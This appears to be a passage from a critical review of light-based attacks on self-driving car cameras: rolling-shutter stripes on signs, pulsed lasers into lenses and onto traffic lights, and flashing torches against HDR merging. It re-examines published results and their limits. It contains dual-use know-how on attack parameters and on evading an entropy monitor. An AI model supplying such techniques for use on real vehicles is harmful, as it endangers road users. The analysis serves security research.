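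GhostStripe1 needs no equipment on the car. It stops the stripes from drifting by repeating the light pattern in step with the camera's frame rate. A roadside sensor measures the car's distance, and the system uses this to calculate which rows of the image the sign covers. The attacker has to know the camera's frame rate, resolution, sensor size and focal length, and estimate its exposure. The attacker also needs access to the sign classifier, either to its internals or just to the scores it returns.

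GhostStripe1 has no information about when each frame starts, so the stripes stay at a fixed but random height. The researchers searched for a pattern that causes some mistake at any height, but which wrong label results depends on the height.

GhostStripe2 lets the attacker choose which wrong label the sign gets. A sensor clipped around the camera's power cable detects a change in current linked to the start of each frame and signals the lamp. In tests on two cameras of the same model, the stripes landed within 6 rows of the intended position in a 1088-row image.

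Someone has to install this sensor on the target car. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dishonest garage could do it during maintenance, though anyone with that access might have easier ways to interfere with the camera. The project's website, *GhostStripe*, says the attack needs no physical contact with the vehicle, but this is true only of the first version.

### Results from a moving car

The researchers mounted the default main camera from the reference design for Baidu's Apollo platform behind the windscreen of a car. The camera's exposure time was 1/1000 of a second. They drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daytime weather. The camera could see the whole sign from 32 to 10 metres away.

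The table compares both versions against the same kind of pattern left to drift. The percentages are averages across runs, except for the minimum given for GhostStripe2. For GhostStripe2, the last column counts only "priority road", the label the attacker chose.

| Attack | Access to the classifier | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the main wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting stripes | not specified | 54.5% | 22.4% |
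| GhostStripe1 | internals | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe1 | outputs only | 73.4% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe2 | internals | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |
| GhostStripe2 | outputs only | at least 89.5% in every run | 82.4% |

Guo and colleagues' headline success rates of 94% for GhostStripe1 and 97% for GhostStripe2 come from the best runs. These rates count only frames with the main wrong label, and the averages by the same measure are about 50% and 83%.

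GhostStripe1's results also varied widely between runs. With access to the internals, it caused a wrong reading in 81.5% of frames on average, but in 96.8% in the median run. A likely reason is that the height of the stripes is random and stays fixed during a run. In simulation, the pattern worked at 87.2% of the possible heights, so a run at one of the others can fail in most frames. At 10 km/h, the camera records roughly 240 frames over the 22 metres, so the median run would leave the car with about eight correct readings.

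Tracking the car mattered as well. A version of GhostStripe2 designed for a single distance caused a wrong reading in only 48.2% of frames.

The researchers measured stability by the entropy of the classifier's labels within 1.5 seconds, which is higher when the classifier switches among more labels. Drifting stripes had an average entropy of 2.55. If the unit is bits, that is equivalent to switching evenly among about six labels. The highest average in any GhostStripe2 run was 1.28, which in bits is equivalent to between two and three labels.

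To test whether this difference would help an attacker, the researchers simulated a monitor that raises an alarm when the entropy gets too high. At a false detection rate below 0.2%, GhostStripe2 avoided the alarm in 73.3% of runs. GhostStripe1 avoided it in 55.6% of runs at a rate of 0.2%, while drifting stripes hardly ever did. With a stricter setting, GhostStripe2 avoided the alarm in only 13.4% of runs, but the false detection rate was 19.5%, which would be intolerable in everyday driving.

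GhostStripe2 grew more effective as the car approached the sign. When the camera first saw the whole sign, 77.6% of readings were wrong and 46.7% gave the attacker's chosen label. Within 25 metres, these rates stayed above 97% and 80%, respectively. Tests at 10, 20 and 30 km/h showed no clear effect of speed.

More than a fifth of the earliest readings were therefore correct. A car at 30 km/h takes about 0.8 seconds to drive from 32 to 25 metres, long enough for the camera to capture about 25 frames. Software that remembers signs would probably register the stop sign during that time and then have to reconcile it with a false priority road sign. Guo and colleagues argue that newer readings may override older ones. They could not test this because, as far as they know, no publicly available driving software acts on traffic signs that it reads while driving.

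### Which signs the stripes can imitate

With the camera stationary 16 metres away, GhostStripe2 could make the classifier misclassify a stop sign as any of six conflicting signs, with a success rate above 60%. "Priority road" succeeded in about 99% of frames, and "speed limit 80 km/h" in at least 99%, whether or not the researchers used the classifier's internals. An 80 km/h sign had 14 possible false labels, but a yield sign had only one, "priority road".

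The researchers attribute the yield sign's resistance to its unusual shape, an upside-down triangle. Stripes can change the colours inside a sign but not its outline. GhostStripe1 caused the yield sign to be misread in 54.8% of frames when it had access to the internals and in none when it did not.

Access to the internals often made a large difference for other signs too. It lets the search adjust the light row by row, while the black-box search can handle only five to ten bands of equal height. The success rate for turning an 80 km/h sign into a stop sign was 99.6% with the internals and 10.9% without them.

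Both versions were less effective when the researchers ran the recorded signs through a classifier for which they had not designed the stripes, and GhostStripe2 lost much more of its effect than GhostStripe1. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label therefore seems to need the car's own classifier or a close copy, even with perfect timing.

In all these tests, the detector still found the sign, and only the second network misread it. The researchers also designed stripes to hide a stop sign from a detector, but tested them only in simulation. These stripes worked less well and needed shorter distances and exposures.

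### Sunlight and reflective signs

The stripes get fainter in daylight because the sun adds light to every row while the lamp's contribution stays the same. If the lamp at full strength doubles a pixel's value in the surrounding light, it adds only 10% when that light is ten times as strong.

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on a one-tenth-scale model road, under studio lamps providing up to about 15,000 lux. The success rate fell as the light increased. They suggest that an attacker may have to avoid signs in direct sun, which they put at over 100,000 lux, or use a stronger attack lamp. Their tests still used much brighter light than the physical tests of infrared lasers and printed films, which used roughly 1,000 lux.

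The researchers also compared a matte stop sign with one covered in reflective sheeting. Both were easy to attack in dimmer light, but in brighter light the attack on the reflective sign weakened more with distance. They suggest that the sheeting reflects less of the lamp's light and more of the surrounding light towards a distant camera. Real road signs are normally retroreflective, so results from a matte sign may overestimate how well the attack works on a bright day.

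Darkness removes the competing sunlight, but it does not necessarily make the attack easier, because a camera may use a longer exposure in the dark, which blurs the stripes.

### How much depends on the exposure

A camera that starts a new row every 30 microseconds starts 44 rows during an exposure of 1/750 of a second and 133 rows during one of 1/250 of a second. A sign at 30 metres covers only roughly 100 rows, so at the longer exposure its top and bottom rows collect light partly at the same time and the stripes blur together.

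The results from the model road fit this explanation. With exposures of 1/750 of a second or less, GhostStripe2 produced the chosen label at a high rate across the range of distances. At 1/500, it did so only at distances equivalent to less than 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it never did. The attack tolerated errors in the estimated exposure as long as the actual exposure was short enough.

Guo and colleagues argue that this is no obstacle because motion blur limits exposures to 1/500 second, but they take that limit from a general photography guide, not from measurements on cars. TIER IV gives an exposure of 11 milliseconds for catching pulsed traffic lights. That would span about 370 rows, more than the sign covers even at 10 metres, so a camera set that way would probably record almost no stripes. The spinning infrared display, by contrast, needs a long exposure.

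The lens matters for a similar reason. The researchers tried a second camera with four lenses, and the attack worked less well with the wider-angle ones. A wide-angle lens makes the sign smaller in the picture, which leaves fewer rows for the stripes.

### A lamp in plain view

People cannot see the stripes, but they can see that a lamp is lighting the sign. In the prototype, the lamp stood near the sign's lower edge. Guo and colleagues expect it to pass for ordinary lighting, but acknowledge that they would need to study whether people find it suspicious. Someone might also notice the roadside sensor.

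The lamp also cannot go dark between patterns, because it would then blink at the camera's frame rate, which is slow enough for people to see. The researchers fill the gaps by repeating the pattern. An attacker can stop the attack at any time by switching to steady light, which leaves the sign brightly lit but without stripes.

GhostStripe can target only one car at a time. The lamp adjusts its timing to that car's camera and distance, so a car in another lane would record the stripes in the wrong place or at the wrong size. The other car's software might still misread the sign, but the attacker could not control how.

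## Pulsed lasers aimed into the lens

An attacker can also shine a pulsed laser into the camera instead of lighting a sign. The rolling shutter again turns the pulses into stripes, but these cross the full width of the picture, over sky, road and vehicles. One research group used many narrow stripes to make detectors miss objects. Another laid a single coloured stripe over a traffic light, which made software read red as green or green as red. People can see the lasers used in both studies, but not the stripes, which appear only in the camera's picture.

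### What changes when the light enters directly

A lens 5 millimetres across collects at most about one part in 16 million of the light scattered by a matte surface 10 metres away. If the attacker instead points a beam 15 centimetres wide at the lens, about one part in 900 of the beam's light enters it.

A laser aimed directly into the camera needs much less power than a light that has to reflect off an object first, but the lens reduces this advantage. It focuses most of the laser light into one bright spot, and only the part that scatters off scratches, dust and glass surfaces spreads across the sensor and forms the stripes.

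A pulsed laser, like an infrared lamp aimed at the camera, is hard to use because the attacker has to keep the beam on a moving lens only a few millimetres wide.

### Many narrow stripes

A steady laser can overexpose the whole picture, which is the blinding effect that Modas and colleagues describe. A short pulse overexposes only the rows that are collecting light while it lasts. Köhler and colleagues calculate the height of the resulting stripe as roughly

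*N* = (*t*_exp + *t*_on) / *t*_row

where *t*_on is the length of the pulse. Their surveillance camera started a new row every 18.5 microseconds. Even an instantaneous flash would brighten about 11 rows at the camera's cloudy-day exposure of 200 microseconds, and about two at its sunny-day exposure of 32.

The researchers measured stripes in detail on the surveillance camera and a webcam, and the stripe heights closely matched the formula. They also produced stripes on four home cameras and a phone, but not on a camera with a global shutter. They tested no automotive cameras.

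An attacker who misjudges the exposure produces stripes of the wrong height, in the worst case more than four times as tall as intended. Domeke lists having to study the target camera beforehand as a limitation of rolling-shutter attacks. Köhler and colleagues consider this preparation helpful but optional, because they want to disrupt detection in general and do not need a stripe in a particular place.

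### How many objects the detectors lost

To measure the effect on detection, the researchers recorded stripe patterns from the surveillance camera and overlaid them on 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos, producing about 7 million altered frames. They ran these through two detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, which is faster but less accurate.

With the longest pulses and the cloudy-day exposure, SSD missed up to 90% of the objects it had detected in the original frames, and Faster R-CNN missed up to 65%. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 75%, which matches neither result.

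An object counted as hidden if no box in the altered frame overlapped its original box by more than half. Some objects counted as hidden may therefore have been detected but badly located, for example if the detector drew a box around only a pedestrian's legs.

Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones covering the same total area, especially when the objects were small. Detectors rely on fine detail such as edges, and each stripe breaks up real edges and adds false ones. The attack therefore works less well in the dark, when long exposures blur the stripes together. Bright sunlight also weakens it, because a short exposure collects less of the laser's light.

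Köhler and colleagues argue that stripes are harder to notice than blinding. They compared successive video frames and flagged any unusually large change. With the threshold set to avoid false alarms, one measure flagged every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks. However, they report this result for the sunny-day exposure, not for the cloudy-day exposure at which SSD lost 90% of the objects. They found that longer pulses made the stripes easier to detect.

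### Collisions in a simulator

The researchers then added the stripes to the camera images of a simulated self-driving car while a pedestrian or cyclist crossed the road ahead.

| Road user | Detector | Collisions without the attack | Collisions with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | SSD | 5% | 67% |
| Pedestrian | Faster R-CNN | 5% | 47% |
| Cyclist | SSD | 15% | 65% |
| Cyclist | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 97% |

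The car braked noticeably later under attack. In the video tests, the attack hid fewer objects from Faster R-CNN than from SSD, but Faster R-CNN did worse with the cyclist, so the share of hidden objects does not predict the number of collisions well.

The simulated car was also unusually dependent on one camera. It used its lidar only to work out its own position and its second camera only to detect traffic lights. A car that also detects obstacles with lidar or radar might have braked in time. The simulation also assumed that the laser kept hitting the lens, which is the hardest part of the attack on a real road.

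### A coloured stripe over a traffic light

In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to make software misidentify the colour of a traffic light. They used a red laser against green lights and a green laser against red ones.

One model of the attack adds the laser stripe's light to each pixel's red, green and blue values, up to the camera's maximum of 255. Suppose a lit green lamp has the values 40, 200, 130 and the unlit red lamp above it has 40, 20, 20. If a red laser adds 180, 15, 10, the green lamp becomes 220, 215, 140, a pale yellow. The red lamp becomes 220, 35, 30 and looks lit. Because the laser only adds light, it cannot make the green lamp look switched off.

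The software first has to find the traffic light, and a stripe can prevent that. In the researchers' tests, the detector's confidence fell least when the stripe covered the whole light. A stripe that ended partway down disrupted detection more, probably because it broke up the light's outline. Very wide stripes also reduced the detector's confidence.

If the detector misses the traffic light altogether, the attack has failed to change the detected colour. The car may also respond safely, because it can use a map to check where a traffic light should be and slow down when it doesn't detect one.

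The right brightness for the stripe varied between traffic lights, so the researchers simulated many stripes on recorded pictures of a light and kept those that produced the wrong colour. In a small comparison with real lasers, this method turned green to red in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with 6 of 20 for a volunteer who chose the settings by judgement.

### Two recognition systems and five cameras

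The stationary tests used real lasers and a small traffic light with lamps 10 centimetres across, placed 5 to 15 metres from the camera. The researchers sent the pictures to two systems, the one in Baidu's Apollo platform and a network built for a competition run by the company Nexar. The table shows how often each system reported the attacker's chosen colour.

| Camera | Apollo, red to green | Apollo, green to red | Nexar, red to green | Nexar, green to red |
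|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board with AR0132AT sensor | 32% | 73% | 28% | 99% |
| Xiaomi dashcam | 32% | 17% | 15% | 64% |
| Hikvision dashcam | 15% | 39% | 1% | 21% |
| OPPO phone | 4% | 32% | 60% | 45% |
| OpenMV board | 17% | 47% | 0% | 100% |

The study's headline rates, 30% for red to green and 86.25% for green to red, are the first camera's averages across the two systems. The paper calls them maximum rates, but the phone's red-to-green rate was higher, at 60% with the Nexar system and about 32% on average across both systems.

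Yan and colleagues describe the first camera as the one used on Tesla vehicles. They tested an evaluation board rather than a Tesla, and they cite posts on Tesla forums for their belief that Tesla uses the board's sensor.

Many of the other attempts stopped the software from detecting the traffic light, instead of changing the colour it detected. Across all cameras and both systems, this happened in about 35% of the attacks on red lights and 27% of those on green ones.

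The researchers also added simulated stripes to 498 traffic lights in public driving pictures. The attack turned 18% of the red lights green and 34% of the green lights red, even with the best settings for each light. These pictures show ordinary streets, so they are probably a better guide to how many lights are vulnerable than tests with one small traffic light on a rooftop.

### Why red to green was harder

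Making a red light appear green is more dangerous than the reverse, because it could send a car into crossing traffic. It also succeeded less often, averaging about 21% across all the stationary tests, compared with about 45% for making a green light appear red.

Yan and colleagues do not establish the reason, but one of their tests with Apollo suggests a possible one. A red stripe turned a green light red over a continuous range of laser brightness, while a green stripe turned a red light green only at scattered values with no clear pattern. An attacker who cannot control the brightness exactly would be more likely to miss those scattered values.

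By contrast, 22.6% of the many combinations of settings tried in a simulated search turned red to green, and only 9.6% turned green to red. The search used few pictures, so the difference may be due more to the particular traffic lights in them than to the colours in general.

The difference may depend largely on the software and the camera. Red to green was the easier change in two of the ten combinations in the table, and also when the researchers attacked a moving car from the roadside.

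### From the roadside to a moving car

In the first moving tests, the researchers avoided the problem of aiming by putting the laser inside the car with the camera. They drove at 5 to 20 km/h, starting 30 metres from the traffic light. Apollo misread the light's colour in successive frames in 23 of 27 trials. In the most successful attacks, the misreading lasted for more than a second.

In the second set of trials, a researcher stood at the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the car, and aimed the laser by hand. The beam stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 trials (87.5%, although the paper reports 89.8%). Apollo misread a red light as green in 16 of 38 trials and a green light as red in 9 of 50. The overall success rate was 28%, a third of the rate with the laser in the car.

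The claim that the attack works from more than 40 metres away is based on these roadside trials. Yan and colleagues do not report how long the wrong colour lasted in the trials, so the finding that it lasted more than a second applies only to the laser inside the car. The car also drove at no more than 20 km/h. At 50 km/h, the attacker would have to track it two and a half times as fast.

Timing is a separate problem because, as with GhostStripe1, the attacker does not know when each picture starts. With the first camera in the table, a traffic light 1 metre tall and 25 metres away would take up about 37 of the picture's 964 rows. A stripe 1.5 times as tall as the traffic light, at a random height, would cover all of it in only about 2% of pictures.

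Matching the pulses to the camera's frame rate holds the stripe at one height in the image, but the traffic light may be at another. Yan and colleagues suggest letting the stripe drift slowly, so that it crosses the traffic light over a few seconds. As a defence, they propose reading the sensor's rows in random order, which would scatter the stripe over the whole picture.

*Blinded by the beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a static laser attack that disrupts object detection without constant adjustment. That would make the laser easier to operate, but making a detector miss an object is easier than making a traffic light appear a chosen colour to the camera.

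### What the simulated car did

Yan and colleagues had no self-driving car to test, so they ran Apollo's driving software in a simulator. They changed the colour of a virtual traffic light to match the best results from the earlier tests. The simulated car began to brake or move off within half a second of recognising the new colour. In some runs it drove through a red light and hit another vehicle, and in others it stopped in the middle of the junction.

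These runs show that Apollo acts quickly on a wrong colour. They can't establish how often a laser would cause a crash, because the researchers replayed only their best results and the virtual light itself changed colour, so the software received an image of a green light with no stripe across it.

Zhang and colleagues describe how this attack could lead to a traffic violation, but one step requires an error in every frame, which the roadside tests did not demonstrate. Real systems may also check the colour against other information. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) attacked traffic light recognition with printed patches and found that a complete system in a test car, which also used a map and information from earlier frames, was harder to fool than a single network.

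### A beam that people can see

Yan and colleagues chose a laser partly because its narrow beam attracts less attention than a projector's. But the beam was still about 15 centimetres wide at 40 metres, so nearly all of the light missed the lens and fell on the windscreen and bodywork. Someone in the car could see the glare, and people nearby could see the coloured spot or light scattered from dust and glass.

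Yan and colleagues also warn that passengers could suffer eye damage from looking into the beam for long periods. They calculate that someone looking into it from 40 metres away would be exposed to the equivalent of a 2.9-milliwatt laser. The usual limit is 1 milliwatt for visible laser pointers whose safety depends on people blinking in time. The researchers worked in closed areas with protective equipment.

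Köhler and colleagues also used visible red, green and blue lasers. They call their attack stealthy because it changes the picture less than blinding does, though a bystander might still notice the light. Later experimenters tried to hide the light itself with pulses too brief for people to see.

### Lighting the signal instead of the camera

In 2024, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues avoided both tracking and timing by aiming the laser at the traffic light instead of the camera (*On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*). Older traffic lights have a mirror behind each bulb to send more light towards the road. A laser shone through the coloured lens scatters off this mirror, making the unlit lamp appear lit. The laser does not need to pulse, so a global shutter would not prevent the attack.

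Visible laser light passes through a lens only if its colour suits that lens, while infrared light passes through all three. People cannot see the infrared laser light, but like the false signal made with infrared LEDs, it works only on cameras without an infrared-cut filter.

The researchers tested both kinds of laser indoors on three recognition systems: Apollo, the open-source driving software Autoware, and a network trained on the LISA collection of American traffic lights. The table gives the most serious error for each combination, or the correct colour if there was no error.

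| Real signal | Laser | Apollo | Autoware | LISA network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | infrared | green | red | green |
| Red | green | green | red for right turns | red |
| Green | infrared | green | red for right turns | red |
| Green | red | red | red for right turns | red |

A green signal became some kind of red in five of six combinations, and a red signal became green in three. This agrees with the average result in *Rolling Colors*, though the result was reversed for Apollo under infrared light. The lit lamp's position seems to matter as well as its colour. When the traffic light was off and the infrared laser entered the green lens, Apollo and the LISA network both classified the signal as green, even though such cameras record infrared as magenta.

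The attack worked on the LISA network with the laser up to 25 metres from the traffic light. In the only test with a moving camera, the researchers moved it from 20 metres to 5 metres from the light at 2.6 km/h, slower than walking pace. The infrared laser made the LISA network classify red as green in 86% of red-light frames and green as red in all green-light frames. The other 14% of red-light frames might be enough to stop a car programmed to respond cautiously to conflicting readings.

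The real lamp stays on throughout, so the picture shows two lit lamps, which is rare on a working traffic light. The moving test also took place at 110 lux, and the researchers expect the attack to need more power in brighter surroundings. They did not test it outdoors or on LED traffic lights, which have no bulb with a mirror behind it.

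## Pulsed light against cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras take several exposures one after another and merge them into one picture. A flashing light can spoil some of these exposures and miss others. Domeke tested this by pointing a pulsed torch at cameras, in an attack called FLASH. On some cameras, the merged picture came out darker even though the torch had added light.

FLASH is a borderline case of an invisible light attack because people can see the torch, although its flashes are too quick to tell apart. The attack also mostly removes detail from the picture instead of adding a false feature, as a laser spot or coloured stripe does.

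### Three exposures in one picture

A road at night may contain both bright headlights and an unlit pedestrian, and no single exposure suits both. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance cameras, explains that a long exposure brings out dark or distant objects but blurs moving ones. A short exposure keeps moving objects sharp but loses objects in the dark. HDR fusion merges exposures of different lengths into one picture that keeps detail in both bright and dark areas.

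In a survey of image processing in autonomous vehicles, Kühr (2024) lists the merging of exposures among the steps that the sensor chip itself can perform. When it does, the recognition software receives only the merged picture and cannot check the separate exposures.

The method assumes that the scene and its lighting stay the same from one exposure to the next. Ordinary traffic already violates this assumption. *Multi-Exposure HDR Imaging* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how moving objects leave ghost images in the merged image. Flickering lamps can also disrupt the merging, according to the camera-testing company Imatest, which calls flicker a major concern for the car industry.

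Domeke cites a commercial sensor with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If these follow one another without a gap, a single brief pulse at a random moment has an 88% chance of landing in the longest one. An attacker can therefore create a mismatch between the exposures without knowing exactly when the camera takes them.

### How added light can darken the picture

Suppose a dim patch of road produces 4 units of signal per millisecond, and the sensor cannot record more than 255 units. The table shows what happens if a strong pulse lands in the long exposure.

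| Exposure | Length | Without the pulse | With the pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.8 ms | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 6.25 ms | 25 | 25 |
| Long | 50 ms | 200 | 255 (maximum) |

Some merging methods blend the exposures directly and give the most weight to those that exposed a pixel well. The patch would normally get most of its brightness from the long exposure. The pulse overexposes the patch in that exposure, so the software discards it and has only the values 3 and 25 left, which make the patch nearly black.

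Other methods first estimate how bright the scene really was. For each pixel, they calculate

*Ê* = Σ *w*ⱼ(*I*ⱼ/*t*ⱼ) / Σ *w*ⱼ

where *I*ⱼ is the pixel's value in exposure *j*, *t*ⱼ is the length of that exposure and *w*ⱼ is its weight. Losing the long exposure does less harm here, because the medium one still gives the right answer (25/6.25 = 4), though with more noise.

A weaker pulse can do more damage to this kind of method because the software keeps the false value. If a pulse adds 100 units to the medium exposure, that exposure gives 20 units per millisecond instead of 4. With equal weights, the estimate rises from 4 to about 9.3. The camera then compresses the range of brightness to fit an ordinary picture (tone mapping) and may darken everything to make room for the falsely bright areas. If it scaled the whole picture down in proportion, a patch the torch did not light would lose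 more than half its brightness.

A pulse that spoils the medium exposure leaves only the shortest and longest to merge. Tao and colleagues report that many methods make errors when merging only these two, even without an attacker, and can make a brighter area appear darker than a dimmer one.

The commercial cameras output only the merged picture, so Domeke could not check which of these processes occurred and had to infer the cause from how the output changed.

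### Steady light and random flashes

A bright torch can degrade a camera's image without any special timing, either by overexposing the sensor or by causing the camera to shorten its exposure, which darkens the rest of the scene. The researchers therefore recorded each scene under four conditions: no added light, FLASH, steady light and flashes at random frequencies. The steady light was as bright as the FLASH torch, measured at the camera.

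Comparing FLASH with steady light would show whether the attack is more than ordinary dazzling, and comparing it with random flashes would show whether the choice of timing matters.

The published darkening rates are measured against these controls, not the unlit scene. A frame counts as severely dark if it is at least 50% darker than the control, and extremely dark if at least 80% darker. For the Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a home security camera, Domeke gives a median brightness of 11.2 for the unlit scene, 68.2 under steady light, 81.5 under random flashes and 9.0 under FLASH.

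The FLASH picture was therefore only slightly darker than the unlit scene. An ordinary picture of the unlit scene would itself count as extremely dark, because 11.2 is 84% below 68.2. The rates measure how often the camera failed to record the added light, not how often the torch made the picture worse than it would have been with no torch.

### Seven cameras, several kinds of failure

The researchers tested seven cameras indoors in dim light, 2 metres from the torch. The table gives the share of frames that FLASH darkened relative to each control.

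| Camera | Severe, against steady light | Extreme, against steady light | Severe, against random flashes | Extreme, against random flashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 0% | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
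| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no HDR) | 27.0% | 1.0% | 30.3% | 6.3% |

The Wyze camera provides the best evidence that timing matters, because its rates were almost the same against both controls. FLASH also set off this camera's low-visibility response in all ten trials, while the controls never did. The camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as if the scene were too dark.

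The iPhone's result is harder to interpret because half of its frames were extremely dark, yet the median frame was about three times as bright as under steady light. The video apparently switched between nearly black frames and very bright ones.

When FLASH was compared with random flashes, the iPhone's rate of extreme darkening was only half as high. This would be expected if random flashes also blackened about half the frames, because a dark FLASH frame would then be compared with a bright frame only half the time. Domeke does not give a separate darkening rate for random flashes, but if they did blacken that many frames, the timing of the flashes made little difference on the iPhone.

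The other cameras mostly did not go dark. The median frame from the Kodak and two of the Raspberry Pi cameras was 159% to 351% brighter than under steady light. The overall brightness of the onn camera's images hardly changed, but the contrast between the test target and its background fell by 48.8%.

The rates in the table seem to come from one recording per camera and condition, since the researchers list 28 videos for seven cameras and four conditions. The Wyze figure against steady light is based on 172 frames. Other recordings might give quite different percentages, although the ten repeated Wyze trials suggest this camera's response was consistent.

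### The camera without HDR

The Raspberry Pi HQ camera took single exposures, so HDR fusion cannot explain why FLASH severely darkened 27.0% of its frames compared with steady light and 30.3% compared with random flashes.

One possible cause is ordinary flicker. As with LED traffic lights, a short exposure can fall between two pulses and record none of the torch's light. This could also happen in a camera with HDR, so some of the darkening in the other cameras may have been unrelated to merging.

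Domeke accepts that strong light can also disturb cameras without HDR, but points out that extreme darkening was much rarer on the HQ camera than on the iPhone and the Wyze. This suggests that HDR made the failure worse, but the cameras also differed in their sensors, automatic exposure and processing. In the comparison with random flashes, the camera without HDR had a higher rate of severe darkening than five of the six others.

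Testing one camera with merging turned on and then off would separate these causes better, but Domeke does not report such a test. The HQ camera's sensor has a mode for merging exposures, but the standard Raspberry Pi software does not support it.

The researchers also built their own merging software that let them alter one exposure at a time. Corrupting only the long exposure changed the brightness of the merged picture by a median of 60%, and rejecting that exposure before merging removed most of the error. These results show that the mechanism can work, but not how much it contributed in the commercial cameras.

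### A parked car with openpilot

The only automotive test used a comma 3X, a device with its own cameras that adds driver assistance to an ordinary car. It runs the open-source driving program openpilot. The car stayed parked outdoors, with the torch 3 metres in front of the camera. The researchers filmed a speed limit sign, a traffic cone, a pedestrian and the general road scene.

The cone showed the strongest darkening. In 23 of 100 frames, the area around it was at least 50% darker than with the torch off, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. In the median frame, however, the same area was more than three times as bright as with the torch off. The picture as a whole never became severely dark.

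The sign and the pedestrian became brighter in every frame, and their measured contrast with the background increased. These results do not support the idea that FLASH hid either one by darkening it. The researchers describe the problem in these trials as glare and lens flare around the torch, and software may still fail to recognise an object through glare even when its measured contrast is higher.

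The openpilot display also changed, showing a green path on the clear road, a red path when an object was present, and no path during FLASH.

Domeke interprets the red path as "blocked". According to *openpilot 0.9.0*, the developer's notes for an earlier release, the path in the program's experimental mode shows whether the driving model calls for acceleration or braking. A red path may therefore have meant braking, and its absence does not show whether openpilot still detected the cone. The researchers did not record what the program detected or planned. Because the car was parked, they could not test whether openpilot would have braked, steered or handed control back to the driver.

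This test also lacked the controls that made the indoor results informative. The researchers compared FLASH only with the torch switched off, so a steady torch 3 metres from the camera might have removed the path too.

The comma 3X's camera may not depend much on merging exposures taken at different times. OMNIVISION, which makes its sensor, lists modes that merge up to four captures, some from split pixels whose parts can record at the same time and others from staggered exposures. The sensor also has a function to reduce LED flicker. Domeke does not expect FLASH to work on sensors that capture the whole brightness range at once, and does not report which mode the comma 3X used.

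Some of the comma 3X pictures had a dark horizontal band across the road. The sensor's rolling shutter can produce such a band under pulsed light even if the camera doesn't merge exposures. The test shows that a flashing torch can degrade the picture from a driver-assistance camera, but not that HDR fusion was the cause.

### Mostly a night-time effect

In simulation, the attack was much weaker in daylight. With the torch 4 metres away, the merged picture became 15% to 80% darker at night, depending on the torch's strength, but at most 3.5% brighter by day. Even at 2 metres, the closest distance, the daytime change stayed below about 8%.

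The tests with real cameras also showed a much smaller effect in brighter surroundings, but did not reproduce the simulated darkening. In complete darkness, FLASH made the iPhone's median picture about 60 units brighter than with no torch. The picture became 6 units darker at 27 lux, which is far dimmer than a lit office, and about 5 units darker at 239 lux. On the Raspberry Pi Module 3, the change shrank from 6 units in darkness to almost nothing at 239 lux.

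The effect also weakened with distance. The change on the iPhone fell from about 61 units at 2 metres to 13 at 8 metres, and in the simulation the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. A car at 30 km/h covers 8 metres in about a second, so a roadside torch would have little time to affect its camera.

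## Why people and vehicles fail to notice the light

People could see the torch in Domeke's tests, and Zimmer and colleagues shone a lamp through printed film in plain view, 2 metres from the sign. Such attacks are therefore only partly invisible. An attacker has to hide four things: the source, the beam, the mark the light leaves on an object, and the change in the car's behaviour.

The table grades each attack on all four. "Disguised" means people can see something but would probably think it harmless. The grades are based on how the researchers describe their equipment, not on tests with observers. The last column assumes the car acts on the error, which few experiments tested.

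| Attack | Source | Beam | Mark on the object | Car's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared lamps aimed at the camera | disguised in a model traffic light, visible on a drone | hidden | none | noticeable: false signal or objects on the display |
| Infrared laser spot on a sign | can be hidden at the roadside | hidden | hidden | depends on the wrong label |
| Infrared through printed film | visible | hidden | hidden | depends on the label the attacker chose |
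| Spinning infrared display | visible | hidden | none, but the device covers part of the sign | depends on the wrong label |
| Flickering LED on a sign | disguised as an ordinary lamp | disguised | stripes hidden, extra light visible | depends on the wrong label |
| Pulsed laser into the lens | visible | visible as glare or a coloured spot on the car | none | noticeable late: missed object or wrong signal colour |
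| Pulsed torch into the lens | visible | visible | none | noticeable: path vanishes from the display |

None of the attacks hides all four. The infrared laser comes closest because it worked from up to 25 metres away and Sato and colleagues expect an attacker to install it secretly.

### How the eye's sensitivity falls in the infrared

In daylight, the eye is most sensitive to green light at 555 nanometres. The standard sensitivity curve falls to 0.4% of its peak at 700 nanometres, about one part in 67,000 at 780, and about one part in 2.2 million at 830.

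Suppose a laser at 780 nanometres delivers as much power to a patch of a sign as green light at 1000 lux would. A camera without an infrared-cut filter can record a bright spot, but to the eye the laser adds only about 0.015 lux. If the sign already receives 120 lux, the average in the night tests of the laser attack, the patch becomes about 0.01% brighter, far less than the roughly 1% difference people generally need to see an edge.

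The eye's sensitivity to near-infrared light never quite reaches zero. Sliney (2016), in *What is light?*, describes experiments prompted by stories of soldiers who could see infrared lasers. Observers sat 8 metres from a laser, with filters to block other wavelengths, and detected light up to nearly 1100 nanometres. Faint points of light had no clear colour, but brighter or larger ones always looked red, which suggests that the light was exciting the eye's red-sensitive cells. Sliney concludes that no true line divides visible light from infrared. Whether someone sees a near-infrared source depends on how bright it is compared with its surroundings.

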